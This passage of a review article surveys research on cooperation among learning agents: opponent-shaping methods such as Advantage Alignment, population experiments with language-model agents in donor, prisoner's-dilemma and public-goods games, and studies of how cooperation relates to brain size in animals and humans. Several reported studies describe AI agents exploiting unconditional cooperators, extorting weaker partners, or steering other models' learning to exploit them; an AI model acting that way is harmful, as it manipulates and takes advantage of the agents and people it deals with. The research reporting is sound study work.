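| Pairing | Dividing items without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
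| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents protect themselves almost completely against defectors, but they also exploit unconditional cooperators. When the researchers trained a new model to maximise its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the model learned to cooperate.

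Instructing a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Advantage Alignment isn't fully reliable either. In each of those two games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo, failed. Training also requires knowing the partner's rewards, which rival developers might not share, though the finished agent can play without them.

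### Is a variety of partners enough?

Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with varied partners could be enough to make larger models cooperate, since these models already learn in context. The language-model experiments are a reason for caution, because the models tested could adapt within a conversation but still became greedy when trained against copies of themselves. Adding earlier versions of the model as partners didn't help without Advantage Alignment, and the average score in the prisoner's dilemma was 1, which means constant defection.

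This doesn't directly test the suggestion, though, because earlier versions of one model are much less varied than random strategies, and neither group trained a language model against the kind of mixture that Weis and colleagues used. Such a mixture may also be hard to create for realistic tasks. Five random numbers can represent any strategy that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma, but there is no comparable way to sample every kind of partner in a business negotiation.

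Differences in learning speed can also help agents cooperate. In simulations, *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (October 2026) found that populations with these differences could sustain cooperation where more uniform populations couldn't. Slow learners kept reciprocating while the others changed, which helped the population recover. But this only mattered for intermediate ratios of benefit to cost, and when the ratio was too low, no amount of variation was enough.

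Understanding a partner better doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), agents that could infer their partner's character cooperated only slightly more than agents that couldn't. The weight agents gave to their partner's interests affected cooperation much more.

Some newer methods also build some of the cooperation into training. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a neural network discover its own learning rule by playing copies of itself, independent learners and two fixed strategies. After training, the rule needs no access to a partner's policy or rewards, and it came first in a tournament against established shaping methods. But in games between copies, which made up 40 per cent of its initial training, each copy received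 the average of both scores. Because this reward is shared, the rule's success with copies of itself is weaker evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate.

All the main results are for two players, where withholding cooperation punishes only the partner that defected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by adding up the advantages of all the other agents, but it multiplies each of them by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages. An agent exploited by one member of a group therefore learns to withhold help from everyone, which could punish cooperators too.

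The fixed number of rounds is another weakness. Small networks don't exploit a known ending, perhaps because defecting in the last round of the game used by Weis and colleagues would add only 1 point to a total of about 100. More capable agents might exploit it. The learning-aware agents trained by Meulemans and colleagues did something similar when they kept independent learners cooperating early in a series of games and exploited them towards the end. However, the language-model researchers found no difference between training on games of fixed and random length.

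Perhaps the most important limitation is that two extortioners become cooperative because each threatens to make the other worse off for defecting. If only one can do this, the process stops at extortion, as it did when Weis and colleagues froze one of the agents. So agents that cooperate with their equals may still exploit weaker partners.

The outcome then depends heavily on the stronger agent's incentives. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to steer other models' learning, and with ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs they exploited those models. When the researchers changed the steering model's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, every run ended in mutual cooperation, even though the other model still had its original incentive to defect.

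## Do populations of language-model agents become more or less cooperative?

Training on rewards can make a language model greedier or more cooperative by changing its weights. A population of language-model agents can also change while the weights stay fixed, because users rewrite prompts, pass on advice that worked and switch to models that earn more. In experiments, this selection among prompts, strategies and models has made some populations more cooperative and others more selfish, depending mainly on how many agents interact at once and whether the rules make cooperation worthwhile.

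### A donor game over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve copies of the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds the agents met in pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up any amount, and the other, the recipient, received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could be repaid for its generosity only through its reputation. The donor saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

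The six richest agents survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote its own strategy. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative in three of its five runs, while GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. One of Claude's first strategies opened by giving 40 per cent, while one from the tenth generation opened with 62 per cent and gave less to anyone who had recently donated under 24 per cent. In GPT-4o's examples, the opening donation fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

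How much the first generation gave seemed to matter. It gave 50 to 54 per cent on average in Claude's three successful runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't take off below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish that, but it would fit the theory of reciprocity, in which cooperators do better only once there are enough of them.

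In another version, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice what they spent from the recipient's wealth. This option made Claude's populations somewhat richer and Gemini's much poorer. Gemini agents punished recipients in 14 per cent of encounters, and Claude agents in fewer than one in a thousand.

### Selection or biased copying

A trend across generations may not be caused by selection. Suppose every agent in the first generation donates 50 per cent, survivors are a random half of the population, and each new agent gives 4 percentage points more than the survivors it copies. The average then rises by 2 points per generation and reaches 68 per cent by the tenth, even though generosity has no effect on survival.

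Small populations can also drift up or down by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the GPT-4o result, because if each run were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would go the same way only one time in 16. Biased copying is harder to dismiss, because new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out.

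Keeping the copying and removing the selection separates these causes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this in October, although it measured accuracy at arithmetic and not cooperation. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

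The agents knew nothing about these rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't adapt deliberately. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens, the initial average, would lose 209 units per round and go bankrupt in the fifth.

In a third, neutral condition, the researchers removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random agents' prompts. The averages over ten runs of 25 rounds were:

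| | Fine for errors | Charge for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. That rise wasn't statistically significant and may have been chance, but Claude may also tend to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy and token use both fell, so selection must have been strong enough to overcome any such tendency. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, all except the rise in token use where errors were fined.

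Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes, although nothing penalised accuracy itself. Cooperation could change in the same indirect way if it depends on another trait that users select for, such as low cost.

### Two-player games with newer models

Some simulations don't need a separate neutral condition, because the result expected from chance alone is easy to calculate. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, then turn them into code. A population of 12 agents started with four of each attitude. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and the simulation ran until one attitude had taken over. If scores made no difference to reproduction, each attitude would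 win a third of the time.

The study tested each model with three styles of prompt and ran each of the twelve combinations 500 times. The aggressive attitude took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the combination, always below the chance level. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, but its lead over the neutral attitude means little because neutral strategies also cooperated with most partners that weren't aggressive.

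Zúñiga Bolívar also started populations with eight aggressive agents out of 12, so aggression would win 67 per cent of runs by chance. It won less often than this in all twelve combinations. But when 10 per cent of moves went wrong, aggression won 52 to 77 per cent of runs, and it won more often than expected by chance in two combinations. Mistakes therefore removed most of cooperation's advantage, but selection seldom favoured aggression.

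Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 61 per cent as much as its cooperative ones before rewriting and 91 per cent as much afterwards.

Each company's model had coded its own strategies, so differences in programming skill could have affected the comparison. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) avoided this by having GPT-5.4 Mini code the strategies of four Chinese models. With the standard prompt and a balanced population, aggressive strategies took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average of 5 per cent matched that of the four Western models. Cooperative strategies won most often in only six of twelve combinations, but this rose to nine when another model recoded a tenth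 of the strategies. The most common winner changed only where cooperative and neutral strategies had been close.

Results from one game or generation of models may not carry over to another. GPT-4o did worst in the donor game, but its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was among the most cooperative models here.

### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against the partner that defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which agents see how many others cooperated but not which ones. Their agents played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

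- **Public goods.** Each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk.** Each player keeps 1 unit or gives it up. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group gives.
- **Common pool.** Each player takes either a modest share of a resource or twice as much. If everyone is modest, half the stock remains and grows back completely. If everyone takes double, nothing remains and it never recovers.

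The simulated population had 512 users. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either Collective or Selfish. For each game, every model had written 512 strategies per instruction, first in words and then in code. A user's agent played one of these strategies, chosen at random.

In each generation, users played at least four games in random groups. Each then compared scores with one random user and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

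1/(1 + *e*^(−(other's score − own score)))

where scores run from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 55 per cent if the other user is ahead by 0.2, and to only 73 per cent for the largest possible gap. This is weak selection, but it operated for 2,000 generations. The model and the instruction also each had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing at random in every generation.

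Copying is exact here and random changes go equally in both directions. Without selection, Collective users would therefore average 50 per cent of the population. The actual averages, over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, were:

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
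| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible outcome) to 100 per cent (the best). Selection favoured selfish instructions in every game with large groups, and welfare fell close to the minimum in the public goods game.

Part of the reason is that a player who contributes 1 unit to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing rises from 0.5 to about 0.97. Retaliation is also less precise, since withholding a contribution hurts everyone in the group.

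Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection. If half the users are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only Collective users, and these groups earn a lot. Group selection can't fully explain the result in the public goods game, because an agent that always contributed would earn more by keeping its money, whatever group it was in. Many Collective strategies contributed only if enough others had, so reciprocity probably helped too.

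Gemini's Selfish strategies often cooperated, and groups of four made up entirely of them did well in the common pool game. This is how welfare reached 91 per cent even though little more than half the users chose Collective.

The results hardly changed when users played 16 games per generation. Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective users, which is further evidence that selection caused the decline.

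These results seem to conflict with the two-player studies, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the way selection works explains the difference. Group size is at least as plausible a cause, because Willis and colleagues got very different outcomes when they changed only group size. Their simulation left out communication, reputations and contracts, which real users might rely on.

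### Rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such arrangements directly. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In single games without any of these arrangements, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The researchers then tried repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player its new partner's record, and two less familiar arrangements. Both are easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

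- **Contract.** The players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, and joining in the defection earns only 1. Cooperation is better in both cases.
- **Mediator.** Players may let a third party choose for them. It cooperates if both have delegated and defects if only one has. A player that refuses to delegate can't exploit one that does, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

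The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the players achieved. The last column shows what happened when models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not tested |
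| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced cooperation when there was no arrangement. When there was one, selection increased cooperation, because it favoured the models that earned most, and those were the ones that cooperated with each other. But the simulation introduced no new strategies as it ran, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would survive the cycles of invasion that undermine tit-for-tat. Unconditional defection also remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements.

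Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with newcomers that had no record, and they did worse when they also saw the records of a partner's past partners. In the donor game, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done better with this extra information. Reputation may also be hard to organise outside a laboratory. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that many standard models of reputation assume central monitoring, which a decentralised population doesn't have. Contracts and mediators have a similar limitation, since someone must enforce the payments or run a mediator that everyone trusts.

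### Messages and lessons

Letting agents talk can help them cooperate, but the effect depends on the game. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, and cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when each player could send one word beforehand. The messages mainly solved a coordination problem, because no player gains by abandoning a successful hunt.

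Talking was less useful in a public goods game where players could also pay to punish each other. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed and payoffs rose slightly. But if the game divides the pot equally among its four players, as is usual, each contributor gets back everything it puts in at that multiplier, so there is no dilemma.

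Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation with a curriculum of simpler games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which went into the agents' next prompt. The full curriculum cut payoffs in the final public goods game by 27 per cent compared with no curriculum. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas, and agents applied what they had learned about defection to a longer game where cooperation could increase payoffs.

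When the researchers kept the same games but replaced the strategic lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average payoff was 251, compared with 154 with the strategic lessons and 212 with no curriculum. The lessons themselves therefore lowered the payoff. This is an example of the copying problem in the donor game, because one model's summary of its experience can change how later agents behave, whether or not the advice is good.

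### What the models already know

Unlike the evolved robots, which started from nothing, language models have already been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, and companies have trained them to be agreeable assistants. Experiments with them can show which familiar strategies survive selection, but they are weak evidence about whether cooperation would arise without that background.

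Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that this game may be over-represented in the training data. The two studies by Zúñiga Bolívar partly test this idea, because one style of prompt disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. In balanced populations without mistakes, aggression took over more often with this prompt than with the standard one for all eight models. The rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1 to 14 per cent for Qwen3-Max. Recognising the game may therefore help cooperation, although the new wording could also have changed what the models understood by "aggressive". Even with the disguise, the rate stayed below the one third expected by chance.

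The effect of training models to be agreeable is harder to isolate. Such training doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the models in CoopEval defected when told to maximise their points. But it does seem to affect how often models cooperate. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found that Llama models altered to weaken the effects of this training cooperated at different rates from the originals.

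One study mainly tested whether language models behave like people. It repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, and it called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise. Of the nine models tested, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as people's had.

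The individual agents were much less like people. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between individuals. The agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also followed different rules. After defecting, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Making a fifth of the agents choose at random improved some of the group-level results but didn't correct these rules.

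The researchers also picked Llama 4 because it closely matched the human average, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen before its results were known. Two populations can cooperate at the same rate but respond differently when the incentives or partners change, so a realistic overall rate of cooperation is a poor basis for predicting what people or agents would do under new rules.

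## Does the need to cooperate select for greater intelligence?

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen, so a large brain should evolve only if it brings enough benefit to justify the energy it uses. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, much of that benefit comes from dealing with others. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey set out an influential version in 1976. An animal that lives in a group has to remember who helped it, predict what its companions will do and notice when one of them cheats. Its companions have to do the same, so a cleverer animal makes these tasks harder for the rest.

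Cooperation could also plausibly select for lower intelligence. An animal with cooperative companions can rely on their eyes, memories and skills, so it may get by with a smaller brain. Cooperation could then make a group more successful while making its members less intelligent.

### Networks that pay for their neurons

In McNally and colleagues' populations of small neural networks, both the number of neurons and the behaviour evolved, and every extra neuron lowered a network's fitness. Each network received its own payoff and its partner's payoff from the last round, and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between these inputs and the output, it could have up to ten cognitive nodes, which combine the inputs, and up to ten context nodes. A context node stores the last state of one cognitive node and feeds it back in the next round, so a network with context nodes can build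 up a memory over many rounds.

Ten populations played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1. Another ten played the iterated snowdrift game, named for two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other shovelled but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. A lone cooperator got 2 and two defectors got 1 each, so cooperating was the best reply to a defector. If the games were played for single rounds, a population would settle at about one quarter cooperation in the snowdrift game and none in the prisoner's dilemma.

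The researchers measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and the number of nodes, which is positive when networks with more nodes tend to be fitter. For example, a population might contain two networks with no nodes and a fitness of 2, and two with four nodes and a fitness of 3 after subtracting the penalty for having nodes. The averages are 2 nodes and a fitness of 2.5. Each network is either above both averages or below both, by 2 nodes and 0.5 units of fitness, so the covariance is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the networks reproduce in proportion to fitness, the larger ones produce 60 per cent of the offspring, and the average number of nodes rises from 2 to 2.4. This increase of 0.4 equals the covariance divided by the average fitness (1 ÷ 2.5).

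In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was rising from near zero. At that stage, a network gains by cooperating only with networks that reciprocate, and it needs nodes to tell which ones do. When cooperation later collapsed, the winning networks always defected, which requires no nodes. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence peaked when cooperation was just above its single-round level of about a quarter.

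An arms race also developed. Some networks learned to recognise permanent defectors and stopped cooperating with them, while others cooperated at first and then switched to defection. McNally and colleagues found that no single strategy drove the race, because each complex strategy created selection for more complexity in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, reciprocators contributed to selection for intelligence only once cooperation was common. When more than half of all moves were cooperative, this selection rose with the share of strategies resembling tit-for-tat (a rank correlation of 0.55). When cooperation was rarer, the correlation was slightly negative, and the selection came from strategies that defected most of the time but still responded to their partners.

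Greater intelligence didn't bring more cooperation on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more nodes cooperated somewhat less (a correlation of −0.23), and in the snowdrift game the two were almost unrelated. But in both games, cooperation varied more in the more intelligent populations, because conditional strategies helped it reach higher peaks before the usual cycle of invasions brought it down again. So the chance to cooperate can favour intelligence without producing more cooperative agents.

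Counting nodes is a questionable way to measure intelligence. McNally and colleagues chose it because biologists often compare species by brain size or number of neurons, but they acknowledge that it measures how complex a network's behaviour could be, not how sensible it is. A network with all 20 nodes could still defect in every round. The networks also played only one game, so there is no evidence that the larger ones would have been better at anything else. McNally and colleagues suggest that abilities evolved for reciprocity could later help with managing reputations or choosing partners, and that this could continue the arms race, but their simulation included neither reputations nor partner choice.

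Strong selection in some generations also needn't produce lasting growth, because extra neurons carry a penalty and bring no benefit whenever a population settles on unconditional behaviour. The simulation shows that the benefits of reciprocity can outweigh that penalty, at least at the level the researchers set. Other evidence is needed to determine whether they did so in real animals.

### Cooperation that needs little thought

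Reciprocity is only one route to cooperation, and others seem to require less intelligence. McNally and colleagues note that the most cooperative species tend to be either very simple, like microbes and ants, or very intelligent, like humans. They suggest that high relatedness may even hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can cooperate unconditionally.

Network structure can have a similar effect. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) simulated 100 agents playing a donation game, in which an agent could give up 1 point to give a neighbour 4. Some games lasted a single round and others continued indefinitely. An agent could act on intuition, which meant using the same strategy in both kinds of game, or give up some points to deliberate and find out which kind it was in. The number of points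 needed to deliberate varied at random between 0 and 1, and each agent inherited a limit on how many it would give up.

Evolution favoured either intuitive defectors, which always defect and never deliberate, or dual-process cooperators. Dual-process cooperators play tit-for-tat by intuition, but they defect if they deliberate and discover that the game has only one round.

In a large, randomly mixed population, deliberation benefits a dual-process cooperator by letting it defect in single-round games, where helping would reduce its payoff by 1. If 60 per cent of games are repeated, deliberation avoids this loss in the other 40 per cent, so its average benefit is 0.4. The agent should therefore deliberate whenever doing so would reduce its payoff by less than 0.4, which is 40 per cent of the time.

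Agents with fewer neighbours deliberated less. Neighbours in a sparse network tend to have the same strategy, so an agent that defects in single-round games mostly meets others that do the same, and gains little from deliberating. With fewer neighbours, cooperators also took over when a smaller share of games was repeated. When agents had fewer than four neighbours, cooperators took over no matter how rare repeated games were, in line with Nowak's rule that *b*/*c* must exceed the number of neighbours for cooperation to spread. Mosleh and Rand found nearly the same pattern in four types of network.

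In this model, deliberation helps a cooperator only by showing when defecting is safe. Different assumptions about the effort deliberation takes can produce agents that defect by intuition and deliberate to cooperate. The model also concerns how often agents use an ability they all have, whereas McNally and colleagues studied how much capacity evolves. Still, both studies suggest that cooperation demands less of the mind when it depends on who meets whom than when it depends on judging each partner.

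### Can a partner replace neurons?

Human brains appear to have shrunk after people took up farming and settled in larger groups, though researchers disagree about how much. In wasps, the brain regions that do central processing shrank as wasps went from solitary to social life. Both cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger groups need larger brains. In *Shrunken Social Brains?*, Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021) used a very small model to explore whether interaction could compensate for a smaller brain.

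Researchers simulated wheeled robots that could emit and hear sounds, with either two or three neurons between their sensors and their motors. Some robots evolved alone and others in pairs, with ten runs of 2,000 generations for each combination of neuron count and solo or paired evolution. Fitness was the entropy of a robot's neural activity, which is high when the neurons' outputs are spread evenly over many values.

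Entropy was higher in pairs than in solitary robots, and higher with three neurons than with two. Two-neuron robots in pairs had about the same entropy as three-neuron robots on their own. But the paired robots depended on their partners. When the researchers took a two-neuron robot that had evolved in a pair and tested it alone, its activity was less complex than two neurons can produce.

This is weak evidence that cooperation lets animals manage with smaller brains. The robots had no task, so their complex activity wasn't useful. The solitary robots also had no sensory input, which gave the pairs an obvious advantage. In earlier work, the same group had found that even a partner that didn't respond could produce complex activity. Finally, the model covers the benefits of company but leaves out the social dilemma. One genome encoded both members of a pair, and selection acted on the pair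 as a whole, so neither robot could gain by exploiting the other.

### Diet or group life?

Biologists have looked for the causes of large brains by comparing living species, mainly primates. Some studies find that species in larger groups have larger brains, while others find that diet, not group size, predicts brain size. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 such studies and found that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the brain.

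If one species has a 100-gram brain when its body size predicts 80 grams, and another has a 400-gram brain when its body size predicts 450, the second has a larger brain in absolute terms but a smaller one relative to its body size. A trait can therefore correlate with absolute brain size but not with relative brain size. Some researchers also use the neocortex ratio, which compares the size of the neocortex (the outer layer that handles much of a mammal's complex processing) with that of the rest of the brain.

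The table shows how many of the published tests found a link:

| Trait | Absolute brain size | Neocortex ratio | Brain size relative to body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group life | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 15 |
| Problem-solving, innovation and similar behaviour | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Ecology | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 7 for leaf-eating, 3 of 13 for other traits |

Leaf-eaters have small brains for their body size, perhaps because their diet can't support larger ones. Shultz and Dunbar argue that relative brain size mostly reflects whether an animal can support its brain, while absolute size and the neocortex ratio reflect what the brain can do. On this view, social life favors larger brains, but diet limits how large they can get.

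Robin Dunbar is a leading proponent of the social brain hypothesis, the version of the idea that emphasises keeping large groups together. Not everyone interprets the evidence as he does. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) compared 83 primates and 85 carnivores. In primates, diet had the most consistent association with brain size, although they also found some support for sociality. In carnivores, brain size was associated with home range size but not with sociality.

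Only some kinds of cooperation are associated with larger brains in primates. Shultz and Dunbar found that primates that share childcare, breed cooperatively and defend their range together tend to have smaller brains in absolute terms, while coalitions, deception, tool use and social learning are more common in species with larger brains. Because these social and technical abilities tend to occur in the same species, they think primate intelligence is largely general. If they are right, abilities that evolved for social life could also have helped with finding food.

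None of these correlations shows what caused what. Large groups might favour large brains, but species that evolved large brains for another reason might also be better at living in large groups. Shultz and Dunbar argue from timing that social life came first, since stable groups appeared early in primate evolution and tool use appeared later, in only a few lineages. But the late arrival of tools doesn't rule out foraging as a cause, because finding scattered fruit may also require a good memory and doesn't require tools. The cause is even harder to identify in humans, because our extreme brain growth happened only once and there is nothing to compare it with.

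### Brains as stores of knowledge

Brain size and group size can also increase together without individuals needing to track relationships. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brains grew to store useful knowledge of any kind, whether individuals worked it out alone or learned it from others.

Their simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, who can learn by themselves, from a parent or from other members of the older generation. Knowledge can't exceed brain size. Individuals with more knowledge have more offspring, and groups with more knowledge can support more members. But a brain of size *b* carries a risk of death of up to *b*²/10,000, which falls as the brain fills with knowledge. For a brain of size 50, the risk is 25 per cent when it is empty, but only about 3 per cent when it is full and the environment rewards knowledge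 well.

Muthukrishna and colleagues ran this simulation for 200,000 generations under many different conditions and treated each outcome as a species. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among species that relied mostly on learning from others and 0.42 among those that mostly learned alone. Estimates for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61.

The researchers didn't build in any direct link between brain size and group size. Larger brains hold more knowledge, more knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups give their members more to learn. The individuals never face a social dilemma or decide whether to share what they know. The correlation between brain size and group size can therefore arise from learning alone, though many people take it as evidence that the demands of social life select for larger brains.

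Under some conditions, knowledge kept accumulating until an individual would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge alone. This cumulative culture led to the largest brains, but it was rare. Populations whose members started out learning alone reached it only if learners copied others almost perfectly. It also helped if the population already contained capable individual learners, if knowledge brought large benefits and if the most knowledgeable didn't have far more offspring than everyone else.

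This explanation is still social in a broad sense, because it depends on learning from other people. McNally and colleagues' arms race depends instead on the benefits of cooperating with others and the danger of being cheated by them. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that researchers have often grouped such different mechanisms together as the "social brain".

### A human brain in kilograms and megajoules

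Most models of brain evolution show only whether brains get larger or smaller, but a 2018 model by Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner predicts brain and body size in kilograms. In the model, females divide their energy at every age between growing the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain can hold more skill, which brings in more energy for further growth.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, uses measurements to set the energy needed to maintain brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year. Most other tissue needs 30. A 1.3-kilogram brain, about the size of an adult woman's, therefore needs about 407 megajoules a year, or 13 watts. In the model, half of this energy goes to learning and remembering skills. Remembering each terabyte of skill takes 50 megajoules a year, so an adult with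 a brain this size who has stopped learning can maintain about 4 terabytes, compared with a little under 2 if her brain weighed 0.6 kilograms.

Individuals use their skills on four kinds of challenge:

- **Ecological.** One individual works alone against nature, for example by finding or processing food.
- **Cooperative.** Two individuals combine their skills against nature.
- **Competition between individuals.** One individual tries to outwit another.
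- **Competition between groups.** One pair tries to outwit another pair.

The mix that best reproduced modern human brain and body sizes was 60 per cent ecological, 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. For Neanderthals, it was 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative.

The model lets researchers change one condition and observe the effect on brain size, which they can't do with human ancestors. When individuals faced more cooperative challenges, their brains became smaller. An individual can rely on a partner's skill, and her partner gets part of the benefit of her own skill, while she must supply all the energy her brain uses. This is much like the incentive to leave a public good for others to provide. Competition between individuals did start arms races, but these couldn't sustain brains and bodies of human size, which require too much energy.

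In the model, the brain grew to human size when ecological challenges made up a larger share of all challenges and even skilled individuals could obtain noticeably more energy by learning more. González-Forero suggests that cumulative culture could keep learning useful in this way, because there is always more to learn from others. But the model doesn't represent culture explicitly, so the evidence for its role is indirect. Culture also requires people to learn from one another, so the result is little evidence that social life didn't matter.

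The match with human brain size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers searched for the mix of challenges that came closest to the observed sizes. How brain size changes over time is a better test. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compared the predicted changes with fossils. The predictions for *Homo sapiens* fitted fairly well, including a slight decrease in brain size near the end. But the predicted brains of Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reached full size much too early, and that of *Homo habilis* fluctuated between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at a realistic size.

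González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose fitting many competing models to the same data and keeping those that fit best. This is now practical because a run that used to take three or four days takes three or four minutes. So far they have tested only one model this way. Testing one model can show what causes brain growth within that model, but another might fit the data just as well with a different cause.

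### Growth without direct selection

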